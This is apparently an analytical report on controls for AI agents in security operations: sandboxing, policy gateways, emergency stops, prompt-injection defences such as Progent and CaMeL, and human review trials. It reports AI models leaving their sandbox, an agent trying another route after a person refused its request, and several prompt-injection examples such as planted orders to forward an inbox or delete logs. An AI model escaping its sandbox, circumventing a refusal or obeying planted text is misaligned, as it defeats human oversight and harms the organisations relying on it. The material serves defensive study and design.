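Isolation prevents the agent from bypassing the policy decision point. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment with its own files and no direct access to other systems. The network blocks all connections except those on an allow list. The NCSC recommends this for higher-risk deployments, and also advises keeping the agent separate from its supporting systems and from the service that runs the model.

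The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in their own sandboxes, and OpenAI's models left their test environment in July 2026. A company should therefore assume that the sandbox can fail, and not keep administrator passwords on the machine that runs it.

Dividing the work among several agents also reduces the risk. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest separate roles called Reader, Orchestrator and Actuator. In a patching system, the Reader would read tickets and security notices but have no permission to change anything. The Orchestrator would plan the work, and the Actuator would install the patch without seeing any text written by outsiders.

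This division fails if the Reader can pass on free text, because that text can carry a planted instruction to the Actuator. The company should restrict the Reader's output to a fixed format, such as a device name and a version number. An attacker can still get the Reader to report the wrong device name, but can't use that field to order the Actuator to delete logs.

### Staging, automatic restriction and emergency stop

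A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad patch, but only if the agent can't skip a stage. The policy decision point should therefore hold the list of devices for the current stage and refuse calls that target any other device. Before the rollout starts, it should also require a tested way to undo the change.

The six agencies recommend introducing the agent itself in stages too. It would start with narrow access and gain more as evaluations justify it, and the company would keep an earlier version to return to. Restoring that version affects only the agent's later actions, so somebody still has to reverse what the newer version did.

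The agencies also want systems to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, three refused calls in ten minutes could reduce the agent to read-only access. But an attacker can plant text that provokes three refused calls, leaving the agent unable to respond just before the real attack. The company needs a fallback for that case, such as a fixed playbook and a message to the analyst on duty.

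The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough in an emergency, because it might ignore that instruction like any other.

How quickly staff can stop an agent depends on where they block it. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 changes a day, spread evenly, and staff stop it by refusing to renew its 30-minute token. It could make about 42 more changes before the token expires. A switch at the policy decision point blocks the agent's next call. Neither method cancels work the agent has already handed to another system, such as a restart scheduled for 18:00, so the stop procedure has to cancel those jobs too.

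### A rule set for an update agent

The hypothetical rules below combine most of these controls for an agent that updates laptops. The software checks them from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches.

```
WHEN the update agent requests a call:

  REFUSE if the emergency stop is on
  REFUSE if the agent's key is not in the register
  REFUSE if the credential has expired or is for another task

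  REFUSE AND ALERT if the call deletes or changes a log
  REFUSE AND ALERT if the call changes permissions or these rules

  ALLOW if all of these are true:
    - the tool is "install update"
    - the change request comes from the laptop team
    - the change request names this package
    - the package carries its maker's valid signature
    - every device belongs to the current rollout stage
    - the time is between 18:00 and 22:00
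    - no earlier stage had more than 2% failed installations

  REFUSE everything else
```

In an example of a valid request, Daniel Okafor of the laptop team files change request 4502 for a new version of the PDF reader, and a colleague approves it. At 18:00 the credential service gives the agent a 30-minute token for that request. At 18:05 the agent requests installation of the package on the 50 laptops in the test group. No grounds for refusal apply and all seven conditions hold, so the software passes the call on. If the agent then tries to update all 5,000 laptops, the software blocks the call because the rollout is still at the test stage.

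The insider who asks the agent to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs has no approved change request, so the agent normally has no token for the job. But if he writes to it at 18:10, its token for Okafor's request is still valid. The agent tries to delete the logs, and the software blocks the deletion and alerts the SOC. The agent also tries to install the PDF reader on every device. This call appears to come from Okafor's change request, so it passes the check on the laptop team, but the limit on devices blocks it.

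A direct request to delete logs would also fail if it came from a dishonest member of the laptop team, because the rule about logs applies to everyone. But that person could file a change request for a genuine, signed program that deletes logs. If a careless colleague approved it, the installation would meet every condition. The rules can't prevent this, so the company still needs its separate copy of the logs.

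### Progent and rules for each task

The update agent does one kind of job, so an engineer can write its rules in an afternoon. An agent that investigates incoming cases of any kind needs different permissions for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write the rules for each task and separate software, with no model in it, enforce them. As in the rule set above, this software checks prohibitions before permissions and blocks anything that no rule allows.

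The model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs new permissions, which someone has to approve. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the rules narrow to allow posting only to that recipient, and this change needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains a planted order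 to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. To follow it, the agent would need permission to send email, which again requires approval.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, they simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, although a security agent that follows unexpected clues might need approval more often.

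*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text may cause an update to loosen them. The solver detects any loosening but can't determine whether it is justified, so the protection depends on whoever approves the update.

Shi and colleagues also left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests because these only steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. They consider such attacks out of scope because the agent does only what its task allows. A false log entry that leads a triage agent to close a real alert is the same kind of attack, so Progent's results provide little evidence of how well it would prevent one.

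### CaMeL and plans that outside text can't change

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that plans. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads outside text, but it has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an address. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's rules.

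Suppose an analyst asks such an agent to isolate the laptop named in the latest alert. The program fetches the alert, has the second model extract the laptop's name, and isolates that laptop. An attacker's text in the alert can't add a step that deletes logs, because the program already exists when the alert is fetched. The text can still make the second model return the wrong name. But the name is labeled as coming from untrusted text, so a rule can block the isolation until the agent confirms the name elsewhere.

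The separation fails if the planning model writes a program that can carry out whatever a file contains. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test in which this happened after the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's rule checks were switched off, and two attacks succeeded. An analyst who tells an agent to "do what the ticket says" creates the same risk.

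Planning in advance greatly reduces the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL and Progent with its own system on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. Progent let through at least 20 attacks, or 3.2%, compared with the 1.0% its makers report. SecureClaw's makers have an interest in these comparisons and had to adapt both rival systems to run them.

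CaMeL did better in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, where it completed 49 of the 97 tasks with a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The result depends partly on the planning model and partly on how well the tools' output formats are described in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the format. AgentDojo's tools don't come with one. Writing these descriptions is a modest, one-time job for a company with a fixed set of tools.

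### Rules about the order of steps

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before any of it runs. A rule might require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens, and checking one call at a time can't easily show that this later step is missing. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planning model, which can try to repair the program.

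Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on a simulated SOC, the closest of these experiments to real security work. They wrote seven rules, such as confirming which machine is affected before isolating it, and one unsafe program to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as the researchers expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT also caught all four unsafe programs that a model wrote, for example after an analyst in a hurry told it to skip the approval.

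One of the seven rules requires the agent to request approval before isolating a machine, but not to receive that approval. Unless the approval tool halts the program when someone refuses, the agent can isolate the machine anyway. A company could easily copy this gap into its own rules.

### How much useful work the limits cost

The table compares how several limits perform on AgentDojo. A tool filter has a model pick the tools that the user's request requires, then removes the rest before the agent starts. FIDES, an earlier design, blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. FORGE's rules instead check where the details of each action came from and whether the user asked for its effect.

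| Test | Limit | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palumbo and colleagues | None | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Tool filter | 4.2% | 72.4% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | FIDES rules | 1.5% | 32.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | FORGE's own rules | 1.7% | 57.3% |
| *NOMOS* | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| *NOMOS* | Tool filter | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| *NOMOS* | Check on every call | 0% | 70.8% |

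The FIDES rules and FORGE's own rules stop nearly the same share of attacks, but FORGE's rules allow far more work. The difference in work allowed would probably be larger in a SOC, because a triage agent reads attackers' text in almost every case. A rule that blocks consequential actions once the agent has read such text would prevent it from doing most of its job.

The simple tool filter removes most of the risk in both tests, but the amount of useful work lost is hard to predict. The loss was about 7 percentage points in one test and 21 in the other. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a third test, in which the filter caused no loss of useful work and let 6.5% of attacks through. A company has to measure the loss on its own tasks.

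Limits can improve an agent's work when they block mistakes and the agent is told why. Palumbo and colleagues enforced an airline's booking rules on AI customer-service agents and sent them the reason for each refusal. The share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% because the agents could correct themselves and try again.

Most of these tests use fixed attack texts, and some use GPT-4o, an old model. In the *aiAuthZ* banking test, two models from 2026 resisted all 20 attacks without any defence, so the gateway could not improve on that result and only reduced the useful work they completed. This result doesn't show that a company can do without limits, since an attacker can adapt the text, and a model can do harm without any attacker.

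*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. The test inserts the harmful call directly, so the model's resistance hardly matters. Of 609 attacks, 18 (3%) succeeded, four of them because the policy lacked a rule. This is probably the best way to test limits enforced outside the model, because the result won't go out of date when a new model appears.

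### What official bodies recommend

The six agencies, the NCSC, OWASP and NIST agree that each agent should have narrow permissions and its own identity. They differ in emphasis, partly because they address different problems.

These sources disagree most about which tasks agents should do. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The NCSC is one of those partners, but in its August advice it describes extra controls for higher-risk deployments, so it assumes some organisations will go ahead anyway. OWASP's principle of least agency doesn't exclude any kind of task, but limits an agent's freedom to what each task requires.

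They also differ on how far to trust models to enforce limits. The NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. The six agencies recommend many outside controls, including a central policy decision point for each request. But they also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and several agents approve moderate-stakes actions together. A second agent may catch an ordinary slip, but it is a weaker defence against planted text because it may read the same text and make the same mistake.

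The NCSC puts more emphasis on stopping an agent, understandably, since its advice followed the AI Security Institute's report on agents that acted against real organisations. NIST's work focuses more on identity and on records of what agents do than on what they should be allowed to do.

The NCSC is still writing the formal guidance that will replace its August advice, and NIST's project on agent identity is at an early stage. The six agencies say that existing ways of evaluating agents can miss critical security problems. They give no figures for how long a short-lived credential should last or how much unusual behaviour should trigger a restriction, so each company has to choose its own.

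### Which controls researchers have measured

Researchers have tested per-call checks, allow lists and the separation of planning from untrusted text, mostly on simulated office work. These limits consistently made successful attacks much less frequent, but the amount of useful work lost varied widely. For patching and access policies, a company can reasonably expect effects in the same direction, but not of the same size.

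The case for separate identities, short-lived credentials and isolation rests mainly on reasoning and long experience with ordinary software. This evidence is good support, since an expired token fails whether a person or an agent presents it, but it doesn't show how often agents would fail to finish a job because a token expired halfway through.

Automatic restriction and emergency stops have the weakest support, because they depend on noticing a problem in time. The six agencies recommend automatic restriction without citing any test of it. A company can test its emergency stop by pressing the switch at a random moment and counting the changes that still go through. It can test automatic restriction by planting harmless text that leads the agent to make calls that are refused, then checking whether the SOC can still respond to an attack while the agent has read-only access.

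## Human review and unattended action

Limits enforced outside the model apply whether or not a person approves each action, but they don't prevent bad choices that the rules permit. A company that wants people to judge those choices has to decide when they will review them, because the timing determines which mistakes they can catch. Recent trials suggest that people catch fewer mistakes than companies may expect, especially when they can see the agent's own verdict.

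### Before, during and after an action

If an agent proposes deleting 40 firewall rules that seem unused, a network engineer can approve the deletion beforehand, supervise the agent while it works, or review the result afterwards.

Approval can stop a mistake before it does harm, but only if the reviewer can see the mistake in the request. The engineer may recognise rule 17 as one the payroll system needs once a quarter, but she probably won't recognise a rule that a colleague set up before she joined. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent systems and finds that approval is the only kind of control that pauses the agent for a human decision.

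Supervision can catch effects that nobody could predict from the request. If the agent deletes one of the 40 rules each minute and the warehouse's scanners stop working after the twelfth, the engineer can stop it before it deletes the other 28. She would have no time to interrupt if it deleted all 40 in two seconds. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often, so they are moving from approval to supervision.

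Reviewing an agent's changes afterwards can catch delayed effects, such as a payroll job that fails three weeks later. This helps only if someone checks the results and can still undo the change.

A wrongly closed alert is hard to catch through supervision or ordinary review because nothing breaks and no user complains. To find the mistake, someone has to examine the alert again, and how well this works depends on how closely people look at a case that an agent has already judged.

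### Microsoft's trial of phishing triage

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this for Microsoft using the company's own phishing triage agent. The trial had 167 outside security analysts, 44 of them with less than a year's experience, after Bono excluded 13 others who scored below 40%.

Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the text of the email and a list of its links. They earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. Payment depended on speed and accuracy and went up to $85. Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups:

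- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, along with the agent's verdict and reasons for every email.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

The 93 emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported, and 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to test whether analysts would notice them. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. To support the false verdicts on malicious emails, Bono reused the reasons the agent had given for similar harmless ones. The Aware group knew that the agent was right in about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and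 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts. Microsoft's access-policy trial did not include a test of this kind.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that nobody reviews the emails it considers harmless, which the product closes automatically. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst who opens only correctly flagged emails finds a malicious one every time, rather than about one time in eight. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

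The gain shrinks to 3.1 times if 20% of emails are malicious, a fifth of the agent's flags are wrong and it misses a fifth of the malicious emails (80% precision and 80% recall). The reported 77% improvement in accuracy, a rise in F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93, also assumes a perfect agent. At 80% precision and recall, the improvement is 48%.

According to the abstract, analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". This is correct but easy to misread, because the Aware group still accepted 54% of the planted false "malicious" verdicts. The control group, which saw no verdicts, misjudged the same kind of email 48% of the time, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

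The analysts did rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts, but only when the verdict was "not malicious". The Aware group missed 46% of the malicious emails with a planted false verdict, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst had only one such email, so these figures represent about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. Bono puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.001.

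Part of the difference may come from the order of the emails, since analysts who know that the suspicious ones come first may relax after the fifth. The Blind group's result could have separated the two causes, but Bono reports this comparison only for the other groups. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because an email that fools the agent may be difficult for people too.

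### A thousand reported emails

Suppose a company's employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. The agent flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious. It marks the other 880 as harmless, including 24 that are malicious.

The times in Bono's table are labelled as seconds but must be minutes. The table gives the Aware group 2.8 for each malicious email and 1.8 for each harmless one, and nobody could open a folder and read an email's text in 1.8 seconds. It also gives 50.5 for the "full corpus", which is about the total for one analyst's queue (5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50). Fifty minutes is a plausible time for judging those 25 emails.

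Reviewing the 880 emails marked harmless takes about 26 hours, at 1.8 minutes each. Analysts who see the agent's verdict find about 13 of the 24 malicious emails among them (54%). The table applies the trial's averages to three ways of working.

| Way of working | Hours | Malicious emails found, of 120 | Harmless emails called malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts check all 1,000 without the agent | 39 | 95 | 310 |
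| Agent closes 880, analysts check the 120 it flagged | 5 | 84 | 13 |
| Analysts check all 1,000 and see the verdicts | 32 | 97 | 133 |

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent considers harmless, because they will mostly agree with it anyway. The example partly supports this. Analysts spend less than four minutes for each malicious email they find among the 120 flagged ones, and two hours for each one among the other 880. But those two hours may be worth spending. Colleagues who received the same email may not have been as suspicious as the employee who reported it, and one stolen password can cost a company far more than two hours of an analyst's time.

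The claim that closing these emails doesn't reduce protection is weaker. In the example, analysts without the agent miss 25 malicious emails, and the company misses 36 if the agent closes the 880 emails without human review. This corresponds to a drop in Bono's figures from 79% to 70% of malicious emails found. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the drop at 4 percentage points and finds that it isn't statistically significant. But a trial of this size couldn't rule out a drop of about 15 points.

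The trial also suggests that a company should hide the agent's verdict from whoever checks its closed cases, because the control group caught 83% of the malicious emails that the other group saw with a planted false verdict. Instead of having an analyst read all 880 emails each week or none of them, the company could have one judge a random 44, which takes less than two hours. Each week's sample would contain only one malicious email on average, but ten weeks' samples would contain about twelve, enough to show whether the agent has become much worse.

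A second analyst would have to review anything the first marks as malicious. Analysts in the trial who worked without the agent wrongly marked 35% of ordinary harmless emails as malicious, or about 15 in a sample of 44.

### Why triage agents close real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors agents make themselves, whereas the phishing trial tested people with an agent whose errors Bono had invented. The paper introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark published in October 2026 that replays four days of recorded activity from a simulated company under attack. An agent receives one alert, searches the logs for evidence, and closes the alert or sends it to an analyst. The sample has 1,247 alerts, including 225 from the attack.

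Five common agent designs ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest made up to three searches and gave a verdict. The others searched for longer, took a majority vote of several investigations, or reviewed their own verdict. The simplest design did best but still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst, which asked itself questions to check its verdict before revising it, closed 70.2%.

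A high share of correct closures can obscure these failures. About 92% of the alerts that the best design closed were harmless, but an agent that closed every alert would be right 82% of the time, because most alerts are harmless. A company should therefore ask a vendor what share of real attacks the agent closed, rather than what share of its closures were correct.

Tsegai and colleagues found three patterns in the agents' searches, one of which was that agents treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless. When no search returned any records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts. The design that searched step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found nothing, compared with 30.3% when it found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong user name or the wrong hour.

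Self-review also introduced more errors than it fixed. One design corrected 16 wrong verdicts on review but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The first usually changed verdicts by reinterpreting the records it already had, without retrieving new ones. A company shouldn't count an agent's check of its own verdict as a review.

The agents didn't investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before passing it on, and four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before closing one. Agents should investigate more before closing an alert, because nobody may ever look at it. If an agent passes on a harmless alert, an analyst corrects the mistake a few minutes later.

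Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that requires stronger evidence to close an alert. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA closed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

This improvement probably came from how the first agent investigated, including an instruction to record an empty search as a gap rather than as evidence that nothing was wrong. The debate between the agents doesn't explain it. The third agent correctly overruled the first 31 times, but each time it stopped a false alarm rather than catching a missed attack. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system.

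AIDA's 3.1% may not hold in a real SOC. Its makers tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack. AIDA did also catch 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second simulation. In the first simulation, all but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. AIDA missed four of those five, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, but an intruder with higher privileges is far more dangerous than one who is still scanning a website. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so newer ones may do better with the simple designs.

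Agents could also have more choices than closing an alert or passing it on. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), the agent can answer "uncertain" or ask for a second round of investigation. An agent whose searches return nothing can use either option, but the company still has to send uncertain cases to a person.

### Agents that match yesterday's decisions

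A company can test an agent on its own past alerts before letting it close new ones. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) shows how far such a test can be trusted. Two of the three researchers work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and their data, published in September 2026, come from a large company's security operations center. For each of four types of alert, their system wrote and revised its own triage instructions until it escalated every real threat among 100 past alerts. The researchers then tried the instructions on 150 later alerts.

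The table shows the results for the later alerts, averaged over three runs. The last column is derived from the accuracy that Chen and colleagues report.

| Type of alert | Real threats | Threats passed to analysts | Harmless alerts closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | 80.7% | 76% |
| Attempts to steal stored passwords | 19 | 100% | 47% |
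| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

For suspicious programs, the system had a perfect record on past alerts but then closed about 12 of 60 real threats. It did only slightly better than the same model without the learned instructions, which escalated 77.3%. The perfect score for contact with an attacker's server is based on five threats. An agent that misses 45% of such threats would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

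Conditions can change without any attacker's involvement, as the results for stolen passwords show. The system was 91% accurate on past alerts and 54% accurate on later ones. Most of the later harmless alerts came from programs it had never seen, such as new security tools and applications that employees had started using. It passed many of these alerts to analysts, which was safe but wasted time.

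The labels in this study are the analysts' own decisions, so a perfect score means that the agent agreed with them even when they were wrong. Analysts in Microsoft's trial misjudged emails often enough that the agent's score could differ a lot from its actual accuracy.

Chen and colleagues propose to keep checking the agent after deployment. Analysts examine a sample of closed alerts, and the system rewrites its instructions using recent alerts if they find even one real threat or if accuracy clearly falls. If no version of the instructions catches every past threat, all alerts of that type go back to people. Chen and colleagues report no test of these checks in live use.

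Reviewers need to sample more closed alerts if they are likely to miss attacks. If 1% of closed alerts are real attacks, reviewers who never make mistakes need to examine about 300 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack. Reviewers who catch 83% of attacks, like the control group in the phishing trial, need to examine about 360. If they see the agent's verdict and catch only 54%, they need to examine about 550.

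### How often people approve requests

Requiring approval before an action can also fail as a safeguard, because people may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The best figures on approval come from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than most security agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted by Resilient Cyber, was 93%.

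A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are approving requests without reading them. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve those 97. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes only that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

The website Hyrax reports a test in which Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, software that judges each command automatically, stopped 89%, and its performance didn't decline.

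Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was making the classifier the default for many customers. The classifier also let through 116 dangerous commands. A security analyst asked to approve isolating a server probably pays more attention than a developer reviewing the sixtieth request of the afternoon. But the analyst may also become less attentive if every small step needs approval.

The number of requests alone can make proper approval impossible. If an agent makes 2,000 changes a day, a person who spends 30 seconds reviewing each one would need almost 17 hours. If the agent asks for approval of only 5% of them, the reviews would take 50 minutes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most of the 15 systems it covers ask about every command or call, although some ask only when an action would leave a protected environment.

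The wording of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often approval fails.

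An agent asking for approval to enforce an access policy should state the effect, such as "these 12 people would be unable to sign in", as well as the policy's name. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that showing an action's effects leads to closer review and better decisions. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. Plans may also contain more to disagree with.

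In a SOC, an analyst could approve a plan to isolate up to ten office laptops that show signs of a particular piece of malware. The policy decision point would then block the agent from isolating more than ten laptops or any servers. This enforcement matters because an agent may keep trying after a person refuses its request. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an interviewee who refused several requests and watched the agent try another route, without knowing whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

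### Do attacks leave time for approval?

If people review agents' actions poorly, it may seem better to let agents act without approval. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells agents for security work, argued for speed in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. His advice included "Give your security team an agent." OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says that fleets of agents can exploit weaknesses long before a response that waits for people can find and patch them.

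The argument for unattended action holds only if attacks move faster than people can approve responses, agents recognise attacks well enough to act on them, and waiting does more harm than a wrong action.

Waiting for human approval is too slow for some attacks. The phishing campaign that Microsoft described took 85 minutes, and an analyst can approve an action in five. The queue causes a longer delay, since a thousand reported emails need 39 hours of work, and at night there may be nobody to ask. Many companies could therefore get much of the speed of unattended action by having an agent put urgent cases first and keeping a person on call to approve the response. An attack that takes two minutes would still be over before that person answered.

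ALERT-BENCH casts doubt on the second premise, at least for simple agent designs using an older model. An agent that fails to recognise an attack won't stop it, however fast it works. The speed argument is also much stronger for some actions than for others. Ending a stolen session or isolating a laptop slows an intruder down. Closing an alert only frees analysts to look at other alerts, so the only argument for doing it unattended is that it saves time.

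Whether waiting costs more than a wrong action depends on the action. If p is the chance that the alert is real, acting at once is better when

p × harm prevented by not waiting > (1 − p) × harm from acting wrongly.

Suppose that isolating a laptop half an hour earlier prevents $5,000 of harm on average if the attack is real, and costs $200 in lost work if it isn't. The agent should then isolate the laptop as soon as the probability of a real attack exceeds about 4%. If the figures for a payment server are $50,000 and $100,000, the threshold is about 67%. These figures are invented, but in most companies the threshold is probably higher for payment servers than for laptops. The company still needs a cap on isolations in case an attacker provokes false alarms.

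The opposing side makes two arguments. The first, from ASD's ACSC and its partners, is that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency until methods for testing agents mature. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This avoids many serious mistakes, but it leaves the organisation with the risks of slow manual work, such as taking 43 days to fix a flaw. The second argument is that, for patching, software that follows fixed rules can provide much of the speed without an agent, as the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on automatic patching assumes.

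The agencies also rely on human approval for high-impact actions. Judging by the approval data, this seems to work only if requests are rare and show what the action would do. The agencies recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is needed. This is sound in any case, because an agent that misjudges a risk would also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

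SC Media's *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats* replies directly to Brockman and calls the deployment of untested agents in production "inviting disaster". The column presents data from SimSpace, which runs simulated environments for testing security teams and agents, and its recommendation of realistic simulations fits that business. It reports that almost 80% of security leaders were highly confident in their agentic capabilities, while teams of similar maturity scored only 30% for readiness. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a score on SimSpace's own scale, so the gap between them has no clear meaning.

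The column also makes Brockman's advice sound more reckless than it is. In *The Defender's Window*, he warns against starting with an autonomous SOC. He suggests that an agent first review old alerts with read-only access while a person makes every decision. The agent would triage live alerts only later, and after that close "narrowly defined false positives" by itself. He also wants people to review consequential changes. He says that at OpenAI, AI triages almost all initial security alerts before people get involved, and people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions.

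Brockman tells companies to start with their highest-priority systems rather than wait for a company-wide rollout, but the six agencies advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read-only access prevents an agent from breaking such a system, but the agent could still leak source code or passwords it finds there. A company could reconcile the two positions by giving the agent no internet access and a copy of the code for the company's most important service, with passwords removed.

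The SC Media column also quotes Flavio Villanustre, head of information security at LexisNexis Risk Solutions Group. He agrees with most of Brockman's recommendations but objects that OpenAI helped create the problem and now wants customers to pay it more for the defence. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the advice is right.

### Widening autonomy in steps

Both sides accept that an agent should gain autonomy in stages. The six agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table classifies some typical actions this way and is a starting point that each company would have to adjust.

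| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Reasonable starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add background information to an alert | An analyst may be misled | Yes | Unattended, with sampled checks |
| End an ordinary user's session | The user has to sign in again | Yes, within a minute | Act and report |
| Isolate one office laptop | One person can't work | Yes, within minutes | Act and report, up to a fixed number |
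| Close an alert | An attack may continue | The alert, but not the lost time | Suggest only |
| Isolate a payment server | Customers can't pay | Yes, but lost sales are gone | Approval |
| Delete audit records | Evidence disappears | No | Approval, or no permission at all |

This table lists closing an alert as an action that needs caution, although only adding information looks milder. The software can reopen an alert with one click, but somebody first has to discover that closing it was a mistake. An action is reversible in practice only if the company notices the mistake early enough for undoing it to help.

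The next step is to test the agent on one type of action at a time. A record of closing printer alerts correctly is little evidence that it will isolate the right laptops. The company can first have the agent record what it would have done while analysts decide without seeing its answer. Where they disagree, a third person should find out who was right, because the analysts may have made the mistake.

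Establishing a low error rate takes a long record. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right. So 300 correct cases in a row are reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. An agent that triages phishing reports can reach 300 cases in a few days. One that isolates 20 laptops a month needs 15 months, and one that handles payment servers may never reach 300, so the company would have to rely on exercises and keep requiring human approval.

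The record also becomes less useful after an update to the agent or, as REFINE's results show, when new software in the company changes the alerts. The agent should then go back to an earlier stage for that type of action until it passes new tests, including some planted attacks.

ALERT-BENCH gives a further reason to make an agent find positive evidence, such as a matching change request, before it closes an alert unattended, and a search that returns nothing shouldn't count as such evidence.

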